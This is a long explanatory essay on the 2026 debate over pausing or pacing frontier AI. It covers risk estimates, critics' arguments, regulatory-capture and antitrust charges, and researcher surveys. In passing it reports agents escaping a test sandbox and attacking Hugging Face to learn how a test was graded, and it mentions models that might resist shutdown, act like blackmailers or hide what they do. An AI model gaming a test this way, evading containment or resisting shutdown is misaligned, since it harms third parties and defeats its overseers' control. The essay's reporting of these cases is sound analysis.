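Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put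 the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these people draw on any "special knowledge" that makes their hunches better than anyone else's.

Forecasters' track records can't settle this disagreement, as a thought experiment shows. In it, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could call a one-in-a-million disaster ten thousand times likelier than it is. But the two differ only on rare events, so outcomes almost never reveal the mistake. Under the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts on different events before the better one had a 95% chance of coming out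 ahead. If they forecast the same events, each would need roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more than any real forecaster has made.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. In the smaller community of safety researchers, giving a high estimate may also be a way to show commitment. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, adds that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

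The events of 2026 have provided evidence about the earlier steps in an extinction scenario, such as whether agents break out of tests, but almost none about the last step. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked within a year or two, unlike forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on world events, were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders, who have the most obvious reasons to exaggerate, came closest and were only a little too optimistic. Being right about the speed of progress does not make anyone right about extinction.

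People alarmed about AI can also reply that if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify a reassuring figure either. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates to justify costly policies, and they accept that there are "unknown unknowns". Their objection hardly applies to the July letter, whose signers put no number on the danger, but it is much stronger against arguments for stopping that rely on Hubinger's 10% or Irving's even odds.

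### The wrong technology, in too few hands

LeCun's first objection is technical. He has argued for years that language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, cannot understand the physical world or plan in it as people do, and that making them bigger won't change this. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, a start-up pursuing a different approach. If he is right, language models that improve one another will reach a limit well short of superintelligence.

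That claim is less comforting than it was a year ago. By November 2026, Mother Jones was describing the leading models as superhuman at mathematics and in parts of theoretical physics. LeCun could answer that mathematics suits them unusually well, since a computer can check a proof and the model can learn from the result, while everyday tasks can't be checked this way. But a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face only needed to be good at hacking.

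LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the incidents themselves. He said the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the attack was preventable, but they expect prevention to get harder as agents improve, whereas LeCun seems to regard it as a matter of competent engineering. His use of "asked" is also a stretch, because OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on a test, and they attacked another company to find out how the test was graded. This looks like an example of a problem that has long worried alignment researchers, in which systems pursue a high score at the expense of what their designers wanted.

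His other argument would hold even if he were wrong about language models. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", he said, as quoted by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, because people will get almost all their information through AI. If a handful of companies run everyone's assistants, they can shape what everyone reads. A slowdown that protected today's leading AI companies could make this worse.

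Yoshua Bengio has much the same fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency reporting on a panel of experts in WIRED, he described both the race between America and China and the competition among companies as struggles for domination. He wants to slow development of the most advanced systems so that society can prepare safeguards. LeCun fears that the rules would harm everyone outside the leading companies, while Bengio fears that the winner of an unregulated race would harm everyone else. They disagree about which harm would be harder to undo, and the events of 2026 don't settle the question.

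LeCun also told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded", and he blamed "paranoia" inside the labs on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has devoted much of its effort to AI risk. Even if he is right about why people are worried, the risk could still be real. Unlike critics who think the warnings are a sales technique, LeCun seems to think Amodei believes them, and he called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

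### Harms that someone can measure

Researchers who study the present harms of AI have objected to the modern calls for a pause since they began. The first footnote of the March 2023 letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose title describes language models as programs that string words together without understanding them. Within days its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a statement against the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including labels for synthetic media. But they wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from the acts of people and companies, pointing to exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that force companies to be transparent and accountable, and thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from that work.

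Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a related argument from engineering. She told WIRED, according to Mediafax, that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. For example, she warns that using these models to operate nuclear systems would add an extremely unsafe component that could fail catastrophically. She and Hubinger might agree about how bad the worst outcome could be, but she insists that a claim about safety should rest on something an engineer can test, such as how often a system fails at a given job.

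Both sides could cite the incidents of 2026. These were real failures with logs and victims, the kind of evidence Khlaaf asks for, and engineers could trace them to missing safeguards. But people alarmed about AI had also predicted failures of this type. The best reply to Khlaaf is that measurement may come too late. Nobody can count how often superintelligences escape the way an engineer can count a model's wrong readings in a simulated reactor, and waiting for the first case could be fatal. Khlaaf could fairly answer that this reasoning would justify almost any fear.

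The charge of distraction is a separate claim, about public attention. Lennard (2026), a columnist and not a researcher, made it most plainly that September in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She wrote that offering people a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that public anger about data centres and alarm about misaligned agents had "collided" over the summer and made the pressure for regulation much stronger. If the two causes were competing for a fixed amount of public attention, alarm about agents should have drawn some of it away from data centres. The two movements were still far from united, however. In November, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026)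 described an audience laughing at a book talk by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx when Wennerberg asked why the movements remained apart. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that the critics still distrust people who are alarmed about rogue agents, even though there is now much less reason to think the two causes compete.

### Serious risk, but no slowdown

Some people accept that advanced AI could be very dangerous and still think a slowdown would make things worse. One such argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Inspectors can monitor a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them or see how people use them. Strict limits on the pace of development would therefore tend to restrict open models first. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai,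 argued in 2023 that if AI becomes as powerful as people worried about it expect, strict licensing would concentrate that power among very few people. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether governments could persuade people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

This depends on open models helping defenders and competitors more than attackers, which hacking agents have made less certain. Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will give attackers the advantage, though they say nobody can yet be sure.

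The other version concerns rival states, and Amodei uses it against a pause, though not against pacing. If American companies are eight months ahead of China's, they would still lead after a six-month delay but not after a year's. So the argument depends on the size of the lead and on whether China would slow down too. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to threaten the American lead. On whether China would slow down, events have favoured the sceptics. Trump and China's state press both dismissed the plan in September, and the ChinaTalk panel discussed how the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot were carrying on with their work. The strongest reply is Christiano's. He fears that China could steal a superintelligence, which makes the worry about China a reason to slow down.

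The same panel also considered how an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures, which would harm people who are already ill. Altman accepts a milder version of this argument. The Associated Press reported that he acknowledged safety measures have significant costs but said pacing would be well worth them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected on that panel that nobody can measure the frontier. This makes a limit on the speed of development hard to enforce, since a company could improve its models in ways that no agreed test detects. Lambert still prefers the word "pacing" to "pause", so he is a critic of the plan and, to some extent, a supporter of it.

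### Whether the sceptics have moved

Mother Jones reported in November that some observers who used to be more sceptical had partly changed their views, but it did not name them. No named sceptic appears to have changed sides since September. LeCun was as dismissive as ever on 1 October. A week later, Jerry Kaplan was still rejecting the doomers' case in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the labs "disconcerting (and plausible)". Kapoor and Narayanan have conceded the most, in mid-September.

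Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, helps explain how people can concede so much without changing sides. He divides the alarmed view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. Narayanan compares AI to electricity, so he accepts much of the direction, but he rejects the speed. One more impressive model is therefore unlikely to change his mind, though a sudden, large effect outside the labs might.

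### Halt, pace or prepare

Researchers who are alarmed about AI also disagree about speed and about the remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since before most of today's AI companies existed, is at one end of the range. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that he and his colleagues expect today's methods to end in catastrophe. Two of those colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

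A halt makes sense if the methods themselves are the problem, because a company that spends an extra six months testing each model would then find more faults without learning how to remove them, and would reach the same disaster a little later. Amodei believes that researchers can learn to make these systems safe by studying them, so the extra months would be useful. MIRI can cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that companies cannot control even today's agents, while Amodei can cite it as a failure that people noticed, investigated and can learn from. His reading is surprisingly close to Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis. If later models can hide what they are doing, that weakens the case for both pacing and the normal-technology view.

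Altman expects progress to remain rapid but thinks it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That falls well short of what someone at MIRI would want. Altman is probably closer to Kapoor, who also wants companies to take more care and expects them to continue, than to those who want a halt.

Others who are alarmed so far want only preparation. This is the position in the July letter and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and OpenAI's official position is close to it. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to support international ways of deciding when development "should slow or stop". Waiting is sensible only if people will recognise the dangerous moment when it comes and still have time to act. Lambert's point about measurement makes it doubtful that they will recognise it.

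In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz advises people to ask whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to get one. Many public disagreements mix these two questions. Two researchers may both argue publicly against a pause, even though one would welcome a worldwide pause but thinks China would never honour it, while the other thinks a pause would be a mistake even if everyone complied.

### Months or years

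In November the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, updated its forecasts. According to Wennerberg, it now expects an AI that can match the work of an AI company's research staff some time in 2027. Commenting on the update, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have stopped people from living normally, through death, enslavement or related disasters such as wars. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

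Hubinger's estimate, more than 10%, covers the next decade rather than a single year. Spread evenly, a 10% risk would be about 1% a year, a twentieth of Shlegeris's estimate. The comparison is rough because Hubinger was talking only about everyone dying, gave 10% as a minimum, and may expect most of the danger to come late. Still, spending two years negotiating a good treaty could be reasonable for someone who fears a 1% risk each year, but not for someone who fears 20% within one year. Mother Jones calls the shorter timeline an outlier and says most people who worry about these extreme risks still expect them in a few years, not a few months.

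The strongest new evidence for the shorter view came from METR on 5 November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving on well-defined tests very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they were commercially sensitive. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

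OpenAI then published richer data about its own work and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Its staff clearly value the help, since many use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. But a tool can be very useful to the people using it without doubling the overall pace of research, particularly if progress is limited by computing power or the length of experiments. Anthropic's models may be accelerating its research more than OpenAI's are, or the two teams may have measured different things. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic's key figures are blacked out. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the METR report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thinks extreme superintelligence within a year is a real possibility, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

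## The case that companies call for a slowdown in their own interest

Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see, at a time when its chief executive was using such evidence to argue for new rules. People who distrust the calls for a slowdown would expect this, because they think the leading companies would profit from similar rules even if AI were perfectly safe.

### What the accusers said in September

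David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, published the fullest version of the charge on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. He answered the call for a slower pace with "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is growing, so they already set the pace and can slow down whenever they like. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints, he told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that overrides product liability, or evaluators with ties to Anthropic to police competitors who are behind. He said they would earn goodwill if they slowed down, but if they held out for their preferred rules, he would take it as "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the firms they should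 restrain.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already accused the labs of creating a problem in order to create demand. On 18 September he added a legal argument, telling CBS News that the law already covers product liability and break-ins, and that nobody should let frightening stories "relieve them of the laws that currently exist" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He doesn't object to a lab slowing down on its own. A few weeks earlier he had told labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Soon after the CBS interview he went further and said that a lab that cannot contain its experiments should close, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

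People who work with open-weight models worried about who would be included. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, wrote that a few leading labs could not make AI safe by working in private. He asked for his company to join Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme, The Indian Express reported. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the companies a cartel, complained that they wanted to bend competition rules and then dictate terms to everyone else. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, supported independent auditors but wanted open models to thrive alongside closed ones.

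The Chinese government treated the plan as an act of rivalry. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The state newspaper China Daily compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

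The Chinese charge has an obvious basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China. But someone who only wanted to hold China back could ask for stricter chip controls without asking American companies to slow down. Trump rejected the plan because he thought it would help China. Eric Xu, a senior executive at Huawei, was less dismissive than the Chinese government. According to TimesLIVE, he said American companies may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive because Chinese models are not advanced enough.

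The remaining accusations combine four ways a company could profit from alarm: burdening its smaller rivals, agreeing with its larger ones to compete less, advertising its products, and avoiding liability for damage. Each would lead a company to behave differently, so readers can check them separately. A company could be guilty of all four and still be right about the danger.

### A cost that sinks small companies

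Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a law requires audits, reports and security work costing $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. If ten of the small companies left the market and their customers, worth $1 billion a year, moved to the large one, the law could easily make the large company richer. Its managers would then have a reason to lobby for the law.

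Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, applies this reasoning to Amodei's audits. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, which approved no new major carrier in forty years. The suspicion also exists on the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for wanting no regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

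In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules come about, using the example of American states that used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from it because the legal shops were shut. Without needing to conspire or even meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

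"Bootleggers and Baptists" has since become a standard phrase among economists. In the AI debate, safety researchers look like the Baptists and large companies like the bootleggers, though an Anthropic employee who owns shares and feels guilty about the work could be both. Yandle's story is a good reason to look for who profits from a rule. It doesn't help decide whether the rule is good, because bootleggers would profit from the ban whether or not drinking on Sundays did any harm.

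Meat inspection is a similar case. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Malone.News that relies on the economist Patrick Newman for this history, says the big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress tightened the system in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, the packers mainly fought over who would pay. They won, and the Treasury kept paying the inspectors. Smaller competitors also had to meet the federal requirements. Inspection could still have been worthwhile for the public even though it benefited the big packers.

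If Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals, we would expect it to support laws that apply to them. Someone who was simply alarmed would also want the law to cover small developers if they could build a dangerous model. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and calls for a stricter regime of mandatory testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's detailed proposal would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that either earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same $500 million figure for revenue.

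Under these thresholds, the small company in the example would pay nothing unless it also had a huge research budget. That exemption is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. The Townhall piece warned that Anthropic would meet a federal threshold while start-ups would not, but Anthropic's own proposal exempts start-ups that fall below its thresholds. The exemption is harder to explain for someone who takes the alarm at face value, because a poor company with a dangerous model would escape the rules. Anthropic argues that the thresholds apply the obligations to companies whose models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

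The thresholds don't answer all the more sophisticated versions of the charge. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend a twelfth of it to cover the same $50 million cost, so the rule could still protect the largest companies from the next one to challenge them. The largest companies also already do much of what the rule would require. thezvi observes that the major labs test their models before release and bring in outside testers. A law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a large rival that has been doing less. Anthropic also wants regulators to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capability, so a company that is exempt now may not stay exempt.

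Open-weight developers have a better complaint, which has little to do with fixed costs. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator couldn't reverse an open model's release and would have good reason to be stricter before allowing it. Even if Amodei wants these powers purely for safety, they would hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

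Capture can also happen after a law passes, if the people who enforce it depend on the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the foundation's founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley told the reporters Huang and Isaac that the evaluators "can't be anyone they know". METR's work in November won't reassure him, because its main finding was that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as Dario Amodei had been saying. Anthropic could easily weaken the suspicion by admitting evaluators chosen by its critics, starting with Hugging Face, which has asked to be admitted.

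### An agreement to race more slowly

Companies in a race spend a lot of money just to keep their places. Suppose two labs each spend $30 billion a year on improving their models, and customers go to whichever model is better. If both labs cut their spending to $20 billion, the better model probably stays ahead, and each lab saves $10 billion. Customers pay the same for models that improve more slowly. But if only one lab cuts its spending, it loses customers to the other, so neither will do it unless they agree to cut together, forming what economists call a cartel.

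Amodei's essay can be read as a call for a slowdown in the companies' own interest. He promised that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also asked government officials to mediate the talks, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition regulators would worry if market leaders asked for permission to discuss how fast each of them will innovate.

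Altman replied on 13 September that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. He was referring to work that gives the public confidence in the companies' safety, such as letting in evaluators, which each company can do alone. He did not claim that OpenAI could agree on a speed limit with its rivals without legal risk, although some readers took his reply as a disagreement with Amodei.

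An agreement between AI companies to slow down carries a serious antitrust risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They treat some, such as deals to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without asking about the effects. They judge the rest by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by several labs to slow down together could count as a restriction on output, and then even an excellent safety reason would probably not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding by professional engineers was lawful because it protected public safety. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each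 set its own timetable.

A company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would therefore have to ask for legal relief, just as a self-interested one would. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but following that advice could get them sued. On 18 September, five days after his post, lawyers for four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of this kind, arguing that it reduces the value of their clients' subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the lawyers accept that safety may require a slower pace but object to a "shortcut" in which companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer shares Amodei's alarm about AI, which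 he fears could kill everyone.

Sacks's description of a duopoly is also less damaging than he supposes. If only two companies lead, each has one rival to fear, and that rival can take its customers within months. Either company could still slow down alone, as he says, but we would expect it to be reluctant whether it was greedy or afraid of its rival.

A cartel should also differ from a group of frightened companies in wanting to cut spending on the race. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which cannot be cancelled. Anthropic would have to pay that portion, more than $400 billion, however fast it develops AI. A slowdown would therefore save it less than the simple example suggests, although it could move computers from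 training new models to serving paying customers.

A cartel also has to stop outsiders from taking its customers. This one would do that poorly, because Mark Zuckerberg declined to coordinate, so Meta would be free to overtake the others, and Musk, supposedly a member, said that research was unlikely to slow. A law could fix this problem, and Amodei wants one. The American Conservative quotes him as preferring regulation of all American frontier companies because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Both someone who thinks uncontrolled AI is dangerous and someone organising a cartel for profit would want the law to cover unwilling companies.

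Amodei made his request in public and asked for officials to be involved, whereas companies that fix prices usually hide it. This counts somewhat in his favour, but companies that want the government to approve a cartel also have to ask openly. His evaluators could serve either safety or a cartel, because they would tell outsiders whether a company was being careful and tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to the deal.

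The details of an agreement would reveal more about the companies' motives. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies might limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do and the use of AI to improve AI. If they tied those limits to safety tests and lifted them when a model passed, the agreement would be hard to explain as a way to save money. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if the limits stayed in place whatever the test results, or if the agreement also covered prices and customers.

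### Danger as advertising

In AI, unlike most industries, warning that a product might kill everyone can help sell it, because the warning implies that the product is very capable. If a system could bring down the internet, a customer may conclude that it could also write excellent software, and an investor may conclude that the company making it will be enormous. The link is more direct for a company that sells protection from hackers. This was Huang's original charge, and it is easiest to believe about cybersecurity. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", a claim that could also serve as advertising.

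The timing helped the critics' case. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* pointed out in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for dominance before their initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. According to the Common Dreams piece, Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, in what might be the largest share offering in history. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's essay.

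The warnings began before the companies had anything to sell, which is evidence against the view that they are promotion. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TimesLIVE. He and Musk did not found OpenAI with others until that December, and ChatGPT came seven years later. Musk also signed an open letter in 2015, but it was about autonomous weapons, not extinction.

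These statements make it unlikely that the two men invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about why the men repeat it now. OpenAI presented itself from the start as a safer home for a dangerous technology, so the fear helped it attract donors and scientists almost immediately. A person can also hold a belief for ten years and mention it mostly when doing so is useful. But Altman's record doesn't fit that pattern well, because he sounded relaxed in mid-2025, when OpenAI was raising huge sums from investors and the publicity could have helped.

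Warnings made to please investors should also fade once the shares are sold. Anthropic went public in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei published his second essay, with stricter proposals than September's. They included mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, but the essay came out in the evening, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of it. On this evidence the warnings have not faded, though one essay soon after the sale is a small test, and a company with public shareholders still has a share price to support.

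The prospectus is harder to interpret. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece, Reuters saw a draft in which Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. American companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if they don't, so Anthropic would have had to include something of the kind whatever its managers' motives. Some critics still see the warning as more hype. CNBC reported, according to the Townhall piece, that the company would also list a public backlash against AI among its risks, so alarming the public would be an odd way to prepare for the share sale.

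Sacks and Huang also disagree about what customers want. Huang thinks fear makes them eager to buy. Sacks wrote that the market "already punishes" models that behave unpredictably, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving customers what they wanted by trading some raw power for reliability. Both could be right about different warnings. A bank may buy a model because it is frighteningly good at finding security holes, but it is unlikely to give that model access to its accounts after reading that it conceals information. A wish to promote products therefore explains warnings about power better than warnings about disobedience, and Amodei's essay relies heavily on disobedience, including by Anthropic's own models.

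### Who pays for the damage

Today a company whose AI causes damage can expect the victims to sue, and a court will often ask whether the company took reasonable care. If a government agency had approved the model beforehand, the company could argue that it did everything the experts required. If the law went further and made approval a complete defence, the victims would get nothing, and the company would face only the small, predictable cost of approval instead of a large, uncertain liability. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, so a $50 million approval that removes the liability would save it far more than it cost.

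Huang and Sacks accuse the labs of wanting this exchange, which has precedents. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* in April 2025 that America had adopted federal standards for railways, telecommunications, electricity and the internet, and had greatly limited the providers' liability when customers misused their services. He wanted something similar for AI, because a company whose models are part of almost every industry could not bear the risk of everything its customers do.

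Even Ball would not have protected OpenAI in July, because the attack on Hugging Face began in the company's own tests. He distinguished misuse by customers from a company's own carelessness, and wrote that the developer should pay if, for example, a model escapes during internal testing and starts scamming people.

If the companies wanted to escape liability, the laws they propose would probably shield them from it. Amodei's first pacing essay did not mention product liability, an omission the Townhall piece criticized. In the second, he wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", as quoted by thezvi. He also wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Huang and Sacks accused the labs of wanting almost the opposite.

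A critic can point out that he wrote this only after they had raised the issue, and that Congress might add a shield to a bill to get it passed. Anthropic's reaction to such a bill would be a better test than the essay. Altman's position is less clear. The "consistent" federal requirements he welcomed might replace state laws, which would suit a company that deals with many of them. But OpenAI had endorsed four California bills a few days earlier, according to Malone.News.

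Huang's alternative is to enforce existing laws, which makes good sense for an attack like the one in July. Hugging Face could sue, a court could put a price on the damage, and OpenAI could afford to pay. Zuckerberg takes a similar view, that liability and competition give each company enough reason to be careful. But the threat of a lawsuit works less well as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. A company worth $2 trillion could lose no more from a $20 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. This is a good argument for some regulation in advance, even if Amodei had selfish reasons for making it.

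### Signs of a common plan

Some critics go further and suspect that the companies, or the people who fund them, planned the alarm together rather than each acting for itself. The Townhall piece collects the circumstantial evidence. The Wall Street Journal published its story about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic 18 minutes before he announced it. He had worked there for at most four months. The first three accounts to spread his message belonged to groups that receive money through a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor and a founder of the Future of Life Institute.

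The 18 minutes are good evidence that Coxon spoke to a reporter in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but not that Anthropic arranged a resignation in which he accused it of gambling with people's lives. The money deserves more attention. A donor who is afraid of AI will tend to fund people who share the fear, and may also invest in the company that seems most careful. The people who receive the funding will then spread the same message without instructions from anyone. The result can look much like a conspiracy, and Tallinn could profit from it, but Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers produced a similar result without a plan.

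Some coordination took place openly. Two organisations recruited the signers of the July letter from competing companies. On 9 September Chris Lehane of OpenAI published an essay that ended with a section headed "Use the window", in which he said the company intended to exploit a favourable moment for new AI laws. Three days later, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication. They may have seen it beforehand, or they may have read it quickly, as others in the industry did that Saturday.

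None of this is direct evidence of a secret agreement. Sacks, Huang and Gomez produced no private message or witness. The subscribers who sued say the coordination ran from the July letter to the replies of 12 September, but press accounts of their complaint mention only public statements by the signers and executives. If a judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers' lawyers will be able to demand internal emails, which may show whether the executives agreed on anything before Amodei published.

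## What surveys of AI researchers find

A survey can help show what AI researchers think because the survey team starts from a list of researchers and asks for their views, whether or not they planned to speak publicly. A court that orders companies to hand over their emails may learn whether a few executives had a plan, but neither those emails nor signatures on calls to slow AI development will show what the many thousands of uninvolved researchers think.

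Campaigners mostly quote two survey results. Those alarmed about AI cite a median estimate of a 10% chance that it leads to human extinction or something comparable, while those who find the alarm overblown cite the 3% of researchers who name such a disaster as their greatest worry. Both figures are real, but neither measures how many researchers want AI development to slow down. Several teams have also asked about that, and the answers offer little support for the idea that researchers are united.

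### Who took part

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites everyone it can reach who recently published at the leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey, which used five conferences and one journal and drew 2,778 responses from about 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on extinction would not be the first to reply.

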